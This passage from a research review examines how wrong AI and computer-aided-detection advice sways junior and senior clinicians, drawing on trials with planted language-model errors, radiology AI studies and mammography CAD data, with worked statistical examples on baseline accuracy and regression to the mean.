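Trainees followed every wrong suggestion and trained clinicians resisted most of them, but this comparison rests on only ten decisions. If training made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the trained clinicians would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant result (p = 0.031), but their test compares the two groups' results as a whole, including the trained clinicians' poor results with right suggestions.

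One of the two cases with a wrong suggestion was also flawed because the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child, called River, had autism. Without the software, three of four trainees made the correct decision about River, but neither of the two trained clinicians did. When the software wrongly suggested no autism, neither of the two trainees was correct, but two of the four trained clinicians were. The trainees' results are consistent with the suggestion having misled them. The trained clinicians did better with the wrong suggestion than without it, which is hard to explain except by chance.

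Leroy and colleagues attribute the trained clinicians' results to scepticism that helped them reject wrong suggestions but sometimes made them reject right ones. Scepticism alone would not explain why these clinicians did worse with right suggestions than with none, since someone who ignored the software should do about equally well in both conditions. The researchers also conclude that such software can help inexperienced clinicians, but trainees were only slightly more accurate with right suggestions than without the software. Across right and wrong suggestions combined, their accuracy was 55%, ten percentage points lower than without the software.

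The software did seem to make trainees more confident. On a scale from 0 to 2, their average confidence was 0.70 without it and 1.15 with it, while trained clinicians' confidence hardly changed (1.45 without it and 1.50 with it). Even this difference between the groups was not statistically significant. It is also unclear which group residents belong to, because the paper describes the dividing line both as completing medical training and as completing a medical degree, which residents already have.

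In a larger study of beginners, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students worked on a diagnostic exercise with an AI chatbot. Performance improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the students who were weakest beforehand gained the most. The study had no senior group for comparison.

### Deliberate errors in language-model advice

Training in AI itself might protect clinicians. Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

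The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

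Doctors who received the altered recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis, they averaged 76.1% and the other group 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, so they probably understate the harm on the three altered ones. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the unadjusted gap for the leading diagnosis would be about 29 points on the altered cases, compared with 14.4 points overall.

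The trial shows that doctors can still be swayed by wrong advice after taking a course in AI. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without recommendations, so it cannot show how many of the mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

The trial was also too small to settle whether seniority helps, and it could have missed even a substantial advantage for senior doctors. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists a target of 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect an average difference of 8 points. Comparing the junior and senior halves of the sample would be about half as precise, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points between the harm to juniors and the harm to seniors. That is more than the average harm the trial found.

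In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time all the participants received three recommendations with planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, so physicians already trained in AI evidently still benefited from warnings about specific cases. But the ratings gave them new information about which recommendations to doubt, so the gain does not show that they became better at finding errors themselves. The main result again combines junior and senior physicians.

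Hudes reports a larger experiment in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, a medRxiv preprint posted in 2026 without peer review. In it, 225 physicians received AI advice on cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain or nerve conditions. The researchers had deliberately steered some of the advice towards a harmful choice. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was manipulated and 2.0% when it was not.

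Only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation, so no sizeable group of them, junior or senior, can have been good at detecting it. But a physician can reject a bad recommendation without suspecting tampering, and about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful. Hudes does not say whether senior physicians or specialists made more of those safer decisions, so it is unclear from his account whether experience offered any protection.

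### Can clinicians learn that the advice is wrong?

Clinicians may discover that a tool is unreliable by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments with an invented disease and treatment. The advice was a label rather than prose. For each of 60 patients, an AI system supposedly predicted whether the patient was highly sensitive to the treatment or not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat the patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

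The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without treatment. After the last patient, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

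| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels affected both the physicians' decisions and their beliefs. This may be partly because physicians who follow a label create lopsided evidence. In the first experiment, they left on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover on their own.

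However, lopsided evidence cannot fully explain the ratings. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. They could have noticed that treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, yet they gave the useless treatment an average rating of 47. The almost correct rating of 51 in the first experiment may therefore be due less to learning than to its closeness to the middle of the scale.

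Vinas and colleagues recorded the physicians' specialties and years of experience but report no results by either. Experience averaged 13.1 years in the first experiment and 10.6 in the second, and it varied widely enough that it would have allowed a rough comparison of junior and senior physicians. Vinas and colleagues hypothesize that physicians with research training might be more likely to test the labels against the evidence.

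The researchers had previously found the same pattern among members of the public, which suggests that being a physician did not prevent the error. But the experiment used an invented disease so that medical knowledge would not help. A senior physician might recognise that a label makes no sense for a real disease, but could not do so here. The researchers also acknowledge that following the labels was a reasonable way to start, because participants had no other information about the patients.

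*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) was a pilot study of 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation that ChatGPT had drafted. For each case, they accepted or rejected the recommendation and then learned whether it was correct. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

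Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about 84% of the correct ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Nobody recorded a decision from them before they saw the recommendations, so it is unclear whether those who accepted a wrong one would have made the same mistake without it.

Feedback did not make participants noticeably better at rejecting errors. The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted that first error. Participants accepted about 51% of the ten later errors, although they had learned by then that the system was fallible. The later errors may have been more plausible. Even so, this result suggests that feedback alone may not explain why Groh's doctors rarely made harmful switches when they received regular feedback.

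In the pilot, Choudhury and colleagues combined ratings of trust, transparency and willingness to act into a trust score from 1 to 7. Participants with more than 10 years of experience had almost the same average score as the others, but the gap between their trust in correct and wrong recommendations was about 0.7 points wider. The more experienced participants may therefore have judged the advice better, rather than distrusting all of it as Küper's more experienced dermatologists seemed to do.

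The researchers describe this result about trust as exploratory, and they did not test whether the more experienced participants rejected more wrong recommendations. Participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores on average but still accepted half of them, so better judgment on the trust scale may not lead to better decisions. The pilot also included only nine physicians, too few to show much about differences between the professions.

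### Fluent explanations and citations

Many writers suspect that errors in fluent prose are harder to resist than errors in a bare label. NEJM Clinician calls this danger a "fluency trap". Qazi's trials do not test the idea, because no participant received the same wrong diagnosis without the prose. Sánchez considers the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Some evidence suggests that explanations and sources make advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown. The explanations contained a meaningful number of errors. However, the finding concerns the effect of adding an explanation, and a clumsy explanation might have had the same effect as a fluent one.

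Citations may also affect whether physicians follow wrong advice. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians also judged whether the language model's sources supported its answer. When the model was wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, compared with 2 of 25 if they thought none did.

The difference is large, but it does not prove that the citations caused the switches. All the physicians saw citations, and those who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the sources supported it. The study also included only three residents, too few to show whether trainees were more easily persuaded.

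Comparing harmful-switch rates across experiments also does not settle whether the fluency of the advice affects them, because differences in the cases, the participants and how they gave their first answers could easily outweigh any such effect.

If fluent prose has an effect, it could weaken or strengthen the protection that experience gives. Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they cannot see the advisor's reasons. A language model supplies reasons, so senior clinicians might resist wrong advice less. But a written argument also gives them more to check, and a consultant may notice a false step that a student would miss. To find out, researchers would need to record what junior and senior clinicians decide alone, then give them the same wrong diagnosis, randomly presented either as a bare label or with a fluent explanation.

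## Separating experience from baseline accuracy

Senior clinicians usually get more cases right on their own than junior ones do, so if juniors are wrong more often after seeing wrong advice, it may only be because they know less.

### One hundred cases with wrong advice

Suppose a senior and a junior doctor read the same 100 cases, and the software's advice is wrong in all of them. Each doctor decides alone, sees the advice and decides again.

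| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful switches | 16 | 15 |
| Correct after the advice | 64 | 35 |
| Fall in accuracy | 16 points | 15 points |
| Harmful switches as a share of correct first decisions | 20% | 30% |

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount for both doctors, so the advice harmed about as many of the senior's patients as the junior's. The harmful-switch rate was 50% higher for the junior, because the junior had fewer correct answers to begin with and abandoned a larger share of them. The junior's final accuracy was 29 points below the senior's, but the gap was already 30 points before the advice.

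A researcher who shows the advice from the start sees only the final accuracies, 64% for the senior and 35% for the junior, and can't tell how much the advice changed them. If both doctors ignored the advice, they would have scored the same without it. But the advice might instead have reduced the senior's correct cases from 90 to 64 and the junior's from 40 to 35, in which case it swayed the senior far more.

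Comparing accuracy under right and wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, does not solve the problem. Suppose the two doctors also read 100 equally hard cases with right advice, and each accepts it in half the cases they would have got wrong. The senior then gets 90 right and the junior 75. The gap between right and wrong advice is 26 points for the senior and 40 for the junior, but 25 of the junior's 40 points come from helpful switches. In general:

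gap = (harmful-switch rate × baseline accuracy) + (helpful-switch rate × (1 − baseline accuracy))

Doctors with lower baseline accuracy will show a larger gap between their accuracy with correct advice and their accuracy with wrong advice, even if all doctors switch to correct advice at the same rate and to wrong advice at the same rate. This holds as long as doctors accept correct advice more readily than wrong advice.

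Recording first decisions removes most of this confusion, but some of the junior's 50 correct answers are probably lucky guesses, which people give up easily. Suppose each case has three possible diagnoses, and doctors who don't know the answer pick one at random. The senior would know the answer in 70 cases and guess correctly in 10 of the other 30. The junior would know it in 25 cases and guess correctly in 25 of the other 75. If each doctor abandoned one in six of the answers they knew and about 43% of their lucky guesses, the senior would make 16 harmful switches and the junior 15, as in the table. The senior would abandon 20% of correct first answers and the junior 30%, even though they responded to advice in the same way.

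### Who benefited from AI among 140 radiologists

Experience did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), a study of 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each patient, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a broken rib. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019, which supplied its own probability for each finding.

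The data came from two designs. In one, 107 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely each read 60 patients' X-rays once, half of them with AI. In the other, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese health system each read 60 patients' X-rays four times, at least two weeks apart, twice with AI and twice without. In both designs, radiologists saw the patient's clinical history for half the readings.

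Yu and colleagues measured absolute error, the distance between a radiologist's probability and the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists. If the specialists averaged 90 and a radiologist gave 60 alone and 75 with AI, the error fell from 30 to 15, a benefit of 15 points. This measure detects small changes that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. But it treats expert opinion as the truth, so a radiologist who correctly disagreed with the specialists would be scored as less accurate.

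Averaged over all 15 findings, the effect of AI on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. These effects are small partly because many of the findings were rare, and radiologists made few errors in ruling them out. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

The researchers had survey answers from 136 of the radiologists and tested three possible predictors:

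- more than six years of experience, which was the median
- a subspecialty in chest radiology, which 35 of them had
- previous use of AI tools, which 73 of them had

None of the three factors reliably predicted which radiologists benefited. The researchers also combined all three in a model, fitted it to half of the radiologists and used it to predict the benefit for the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09.

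The researchers also split the radiologists by how much each had actually benefited. The upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. Sorting people by their results always produces a difference, so the researchers first adjusted individual results towards the average to reduce the role of chance. Radiologists therefore seemed to differ in how they responded to AI, but the three characteristics did not capture those differences. The margins of error for the predicted groups are about 0.3 points either way, so experience could still have a modest effect.

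The AI's own error was a much better predictor of how the radiologists' error changed. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was 20 to 40 points out, their error rose by 1.5 points, and when it was more than 80 points out, their error rose by 16.8 points. The last figure comes from only 371 judgments, compared with more than 176,000 in the most accurate range. More accurate predictions brought more benefit for eight of the 15 findings and less for two, with no clear trend for the rest.

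The radiologists' error rose by about 3 to 5 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 60 points too high, but fell by about 2 to 3 points when it was too low by the same amount. One possible reason is that radiologists working alone tended to give higher probabilities than the specialists, so a low number from the AI moved their estimates closer to the specialists'. But Yu and colleagues used the AI's real predictions, so they could not separate the effect of an error from the features of the case that caused it, and they warn against drawing conclusions about how radiologists think.

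### Why accurate AI did not help on average

Yu's data come from a larger experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 227 radiologists and adds a third design, in which participants read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it. The experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to one of its registrations, Agarwal (2023), *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*.

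The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet it did not improve their accuracy on average. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Someone who weighs the evidence perfectly has b = d = 1. The researchers define "automation bias" as b > d, meaning that a person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own judgment. They found the opposite, which they call "automation neglect".

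The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a finding at 4 to 1 (80%), and the AI's evidence alone also favours it by 4 to 1. If the two were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1 (94%). But if the AI has mostly picked up the same shadow as the radiologist, its evidence might multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving 6 to 1 (86%). A radiologist who treated the evidence as independent would then be too confident, at 94% instead of 86%.

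In this model, giving the AI too little weight cannot make a radiologist less accurate than having no AI, but double counting can. This explains how AI can harm decisions even among people generally reluctant to follow it. But the model describes radiologists as a group and does not show whether juniors double count more than seniors.

### Regression to the mean

Yu and colleagues also tested whether radiologists who were less accurate on their own benefited more from AI. Their apparent extra benefit was largely due to regression to the mean. People who do unusually badly on one occasion have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, so they tend to do better next time even without help.

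The table shows four invented radiologists and an AI that has no effect. A and B have a true average error of 8 points, and C and D have one of 12. In the unaided session, good or bad luck moves each result by 2 points. In the session with AI, each radiologist performs at their true level.

| Radiologist | True error | Unaided result | Result with AI | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
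| B | 8 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| D | 12 | 14 | 12 | +2 |

D, who has the worst unaided result, seems to gain 2 points from a useless tool, while A, who has the best, seems to lose 2. A line fitted through the four results has a slope of 0.5, so each extra point of unaided error appears to bring half a point of benefit. When the AI does nothing, this false slope depends on how much of the variation in unaided results is luck:

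false slope = variance from luck ÷ (variance from skill + variance from luck)

In the example, both variances are 4, so the slope is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. If all the radiologists were equally skilled, the slope would be 1.

Researchers can fix this with split sampling, measuring skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. D's bad luck on the first set then does not affect the second, where D's expected error is 12 with or without AI. The expected benefit is zero for all four radiologists, and the false slope disappears.

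Split sampling leaves a smaller problem, because luck still affects the measure of skill and makes any real relationship look weaker than it is. In the example, half of the variation in unaided results comes from luck, so a real slope of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the share of variation that came from skill and dividing the observed slope by it, which here would give 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.

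When the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, the corrected slope was 0.357 and highly significant. At that slope, a radiologist whose unaided error was 10 points higher than a colleague's would gain about 3.6 points more from AI. With separate cases, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. Three of the 15 individual findings they tested had significant slopes, but none did after correction for the number of tests.

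A weak link between skill and benefit is therefore still possible, but the common claim that AI helps the weakest readers most has little support. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

Other studies that sort people by their first answers may have the same flaw. In Yaniv's experiments on historical dates, the less accurate participants gained most from advice, but he grouped them by their first answers to the same questions he used to measure the gain. Some had probably just guessed badly, and they might not have gained as much on new questions.

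### Overall benefit and resistance to wrong advice

Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit of a real model, not resistance to planted errors. As in Lee's study of chest X-rays, gains from right advice could hide losses from wrong advice. For example, if an AI is right for 90 patients and wrong for 10, a junior who gains 2 points on each right prediction and loses 15 on each wrong one gains an average of 0.3 points per patient. A senior who gains 1 point and loses 6 has the same average gain, even though each wrong prediction harms the junior more than twice as much.

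Yu and colleagues could have looked for this pattern by comparing the effect of large AI errors on radiologists with more and less experience, but they analysed experience and AI error separately. Very large errors were probably too rare for a precise comparison anyway.

The study also included only radiologists, not medical students or general practitioners, so its results don't rule out a large gap between beginners and experts, or between generalists and specialists such as those in Gaube's experiments. They are mainly evidence against using years in practice to predict which qualified radiologists will benefit.

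### Room to improve in the pooled reviews

Two reviews seem to contradict Yu's result. In *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024) pooled ten studies and concluded that clinicians with the least dermatology experience may benefit most from AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) compared readers by years of experience in 13 studies and concluded that AI could help juniors catch up with seniors.

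Both reviews avoid regression to the mean as a source of differences between groups because they grouped clinicians by training or years of experience. These were fixed before anyone read a case, so an unusually low score in the unaided session could not put a clinician in the "inexperienced" group.

Ceiling effects occur when people who already do well have little room to improve. A reader who finds 95% of cancers can gain at most 5 percentage points, while one who finds 60% can gain 40. Split sampling does not remove this effect because, unlike regression to the mean, it reflects a real difference between readers. One way to allow for it is to calculate what share of each group's errors disappeared with AI. The table gives these figures for sensitivity, the share of cancers that readers identify, and specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that they correctly clear.

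| Group | Sensitivity, alone and with AI | Share of missed cancers avoided | Specificity, alone and with AI | Share of false alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakowski: dermatologists | 81.8%, then 86.5% | 26% | 79.2%, then 87.2% | 38% |
| Krakowski: residents and interns | 77.8%, then 85.4% | 34% | 80.1%, then 87.6% | 38% |
| Krakowski: other clinicians and students | 66.3%, then 79.3% | 39% | 70.1%, then 80.9% | 36% |
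| Zhao: 10 years or more | 77%, then 85% | 35% | 88%, then 93% | 42% |
| Zhao: 5 to 9 years | 63%, then 77% | 38% | 79%, then 89% | 48% |
| Zhao: under 5 years | 62%, then 77% | 39% | 88%, then 91% | 25% |

Much of the juniors' advantage disappears when gains are measured as the share of errors avoided. In Zhao's review, the least experienced readers gained 15 points of sensitivity and the most experienced gained 8, but both groups missed over a third fewer cancers. In Krakowski's, false alarms fell by a similar share in all three groups. The only substantial difference left is in missed skin cancers, which fell by 39% for the non-dermatologists and 26% for the dermatologists. This adjustment is imperfect because the few cancers that experts miss may be the hardest to find, even with help.

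The comparisons between groups have other weaknesses. Krakowski and colleagues included seven studies with dermatologists but only four with non-dermatologists, so the groups differed in the images and tools they used as well as in training. The significance tests show that each group improved, but not that one improved more than another, and the researchers advise caution about the subgroups. In most of the studies, the same person diagnosed each case first without AI and then with it, so some of the gain may come from a second look.

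Many of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed had only one reader at a given level of experience, and the researchers did not formally compare the groups. For the least experienced readers working alone, the plausible range for sensitivity is 44% to 77%, which includes the estimate for the most experienced readers.

Neither review shows whether experience matters apart from baseline accuracy, because the less experienced groups usually started out less accurate. Both reviews also combine results from correct and incorrect advice. Krakowski and colleagues note that clinicians performed worse with incorrect advice in two of the studies they reviewed, but they did not compare this harm between experienced and inexperienced clinicians.

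### A design that would settle it

To separate experience from baseline accuracy, researchers need to compare junior and senior clinicians who are equally accurate without decision support. Such clinicians exist because years in practice are only a rough guide to skill. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (Yanagawa, Nagatani and colleagues, 2025), two chest radiologists judged whether lung tumours were invasive. Without AI, the radiologist with 26 years of experience was right 77.0% of the time, and the one with 15 years was right 83.7% of the time. With AI, the more senior radiologist improved to 87.2%, while the other stayed at 83.7%.

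Two readers are too few to establish a pattern, and the senior radiologist's gain may partly reflect a greater willingness to call tumours invasive. About 85% of the tumours were invasive, so answering "invasive" every time would have scored about 85%. Still, sorting these two radiologists by years of experience would have put the less accurate one in the "expert" group.

Researchers should therefore measure skill directly, using cases outside the main test. The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* did this with an online training platform. Its 41 participants completed three introductory levels, and the researchers grouped them by score as low, medium or high. They called this score "experience", although it is closer to baseline accuracy. A study that also recorded years in practice could examine experience and baseline accuracy separately.

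After matching juniors and seniors on such a test, the researchers would give them new cases to diagnose alone, show them advice and ask for a second decision. A minority of the advice would contain planted errors, and everyone would see the same errors on the same cases. For some cases, participants would take a second look without advice, so that the researchers could subtract the changes in diagnosis that happen without it.

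The study would have to be larger than most so far. To detect a difference between harmful-switch rates of 20% and 30%, by a standard calculation, the study would need about 290 correct first decisions followed by wrong advice in each group. If the matched readers were right 65% of the time without advice, each group would need about 450 readings with wrong advice, or 45 people who each see ten planted errors. The number would be higher in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If the difference were only 5 points, the study would need almost four times as many readings.

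The accuracy of Küper's dermatologists did not vary with experience, but the more experienced ones resisted good advice as well as bad. A study that matches juniors and seniors on accuracy should therefore count helpful switches as well as harmful ones. If the juniors made more harmful switches but no more helpful ones, they would be worse than the seniors at recognising bad advice, and a lack of diagnostic knowledge alone would be unlikely to explain this.

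## Easy and difficult cases

Doctors with the same baseline accuracy still find some cases harder than others, so the effect of advice depends on the case as well as on the person who receives it. Researchers use "difficult" in several senses. They may mean that many clinicians get a case wrong unaided, or that the software tends to give wrong advice about it. A heavy workload can also make a task difficult even when each decision is simple, for example if a doctor has to check eight medicines instead of three or if colleagues keep interrupting.

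A case that is hard for clinicians may be easy for the tool, and vice versa. Software might find a tiny cluster of calcium specks that a tired reader overlooks. It might also mark a skin fold that no radiologist would mistake for a tumour. Radiologists and software can both miss a faint mass in dense breast tissue.

Wrong advice should do the most harm when a case is hard for both the clinician and the tool. If the case is hard only for the tool, the clinician usually has good evidence against wrong advice. If it is hard only for clinicians, the advice is usually right and can correct many mistakes. When the case is hard for both, the advice is often wrong, and a clinician who has reached the right answer has only weak evidence for it and may give it up. Clinicians who got the case wrong unaided have no right answer to give up, so wrong advice on these cases should mainly reduce the accuracy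 of the most skilled clinicians.

### Fifty readers and 60 cancers

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed a British trial of CAD in breast screening, which used the R2 ImageChecker M1000. The trial's 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians. Each read the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with CAD and once without, in random order.

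The original researchers reported in 2004 that CAD made no significant difference to readers' sensitivity or specificity. They also found no evidence that it affected able and less able readers differently.

Povyakalo and colleagues first measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. A cancer that 20 of the 50 readers missed had a difficulty of 0.4. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of 0 because every reader found them, and the average difficulty was 0.24.

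They then measured each reader's skill without CAD:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls healthy women as often as women with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The average was 0.57, the score a reader would get by recalling 75% of women with cancer and clearing 82% of healthy women. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

Next, the researchers fitted two statistical models to estimate how likely a reader with a given level of skill was to recall a woman whose cancer had a given difficulty. One model used the readings without CAD and the other used those with it. The difference between the two estimates was the impact of CAD:

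impact = probability of recall with CAD − probability of recall without CAD

The largest estimated gain was for a reader with a skill of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28, where the probability of recall rose from 66% to 75%. The largest loss was for a reader with a skill of 0.76 and a cancer that half the readers missed, where the probability fell from 74% to 51%.

To check the models against the actual readings, the researchers split the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With CAD, the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most skilled readers' sensitivity for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). On average, each of the 44 detected less than one additional cancer, while each of the six detected about two fewer. Povyakalo and colleagues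 conclude that the original trial found no overall effect because the gains and losses cancelled out.

Like the readers, CAD did worse on the harder cancers, correctly marking only 4 of 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. In the table, a chance of harm is a cancer that the reader finds unaided but CAD fails to mark, and a chance to help is one that the reader misses but CAD marks. The last two columns assume that the readers' misses and CAD's misses are unrelated within each row.

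| Readers and cancers | Found without CAD | Correctly marked by CAD | Chances of harm per 100 cancers | Chances to help per 100 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less skilled readers, easier cancers | 89.8% | 82.2% | 16 | 8 |
| 44 less skilled readers, harder cancers | 29.3% | 26.7% | 21 | 19 |
| 6 most skilled readers, easier cancers | 92.2% | 82.2% | 16 | 6 |
| 6 most skilled readers, harder cancers | 40.4% | 26.7% | 30 | 16 |

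On the harder cancers, CAD had almost twice as many chances to harm the most skilled readers' decisions as to help them. For the other readers, chances of harm and help were about equal. On the easier cancers, chances of harm also outnumbered chances to help, yet the less skilled readers improved slightly. They presumably saw most of these cancers clearly enough to recall the woman without a CAD mark.

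### Six readers and a cut-off set afterwards

The loss among the most skilled readers is based on little data. Without CAD, they made the right decision in 36 of 89 readings of the harder cancers, so a fall of 14.5 percentage points is about 13 decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. They chose the cut-offs after plotting the estimated impact, and set the one for skill where it seemed to separate readers CAD had helped from those it had hindered. A group chosen this way will tend to look harmed, and the confidence interval is not adjusted for this.

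Regression to the mean could also have contributed, because the researchers measured skill on the same unaided readings that they compared with the CAD readings. Some of the six may have been lucky without CAD. The researchers reply that readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their unaided sensitivity (p = 0.08), so they do not believe it had much influence. This answer is weak because sensitivity is part of the skill score by definition, and a correlation that narrowly misses significance among 50 readers may still be real.

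By the published counts, the six readers found 40% of the harder cancers without CAD, compared with 31% for all 50 readers. If luck alone explained that advantage, their sensitivity would have fallen by about 10 points on a second reading even if CAD had no effect, and a fall of that size is within the confidence interval for the measured loss. Some of the advantage was probably skill, so luck should explain less than 10 points, but the size of CAD's own effect remains very uncertain.

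Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) had already tried to avoid this problem in *CAD in mammography* by averaging skill and difficulty over the readings with and without CAD. When they analysed individual lesions from the same trial, the most skilled 10% to 20% of readers still seemed to do worse with CAD on lesions of medium difficulty. This is not independent confirmation, because the readers and mammograms were the same.

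CAD had marked these lesions correctly, so missing marks cannot have caused the loss. The researchers suggest that marks may distract skilled readers, or that readers who see many false marks learn to be less suspicious of a doubtful area when CAD marks it.

The 2008 analysis gives clearer evidence of how missing marks affect readers as a whole. CAD had correctly marked 48 of the 82 cancerous features. With CAD, readers rated those 48 as suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often and the other 34 as suspicious 3.7 points less often. These changes almost cancelled out, so readers' average performance hardly changed even though they had responded to CAD.

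### Cancers the software left unmarked

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested the effect of missing marks with a new set of 60 mammograms. Thirty showed cancer, and the same software had failed on 20 of them. Twenty readers from the original trial read the set with CAD, and 19 other readers read it without.

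| What CAD did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The cancers with no marks were hard for readers too, who recalled fewer than half of them without CAD. Six senior readers reviewed all 30 cancers, knowing where they were, and their ratings suggested that six of them were probably invisible on the mammogram. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded those six, readers using CAD recalled 33% of the remaining cancers with no marks, and readers without CAD recalled 54%.

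The researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. The readers with CAD also did worse on correctly marked cancers and recalled slightly fewer healthy women, although neither difference was statistically significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, the effect of having no marks would be about 16 points instead of 25.

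These readers also had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. Each of the original trial's three sets contained 6 to 11 unmarked normal mammograms but only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer. Nobody had told the readers that the software would miss far more cancers than before.

*Computer Aided Detection*, a later handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, suggests that missing marks may falsely reassure readers about doubtful areas. It also suggests that readers who know marks are coming may become less willing to recall a woman at first look, and may expect CAD to flag anything serious. A count of harmful switches would not include this second kind of harm, because these readers never change a decision.

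The chapter also describes an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues varied the accuracy of the marks. When they made the marks less accurate, seven radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. This supports the view that the tool's errors can cause missed cancers, apart from any difficulty of the images.

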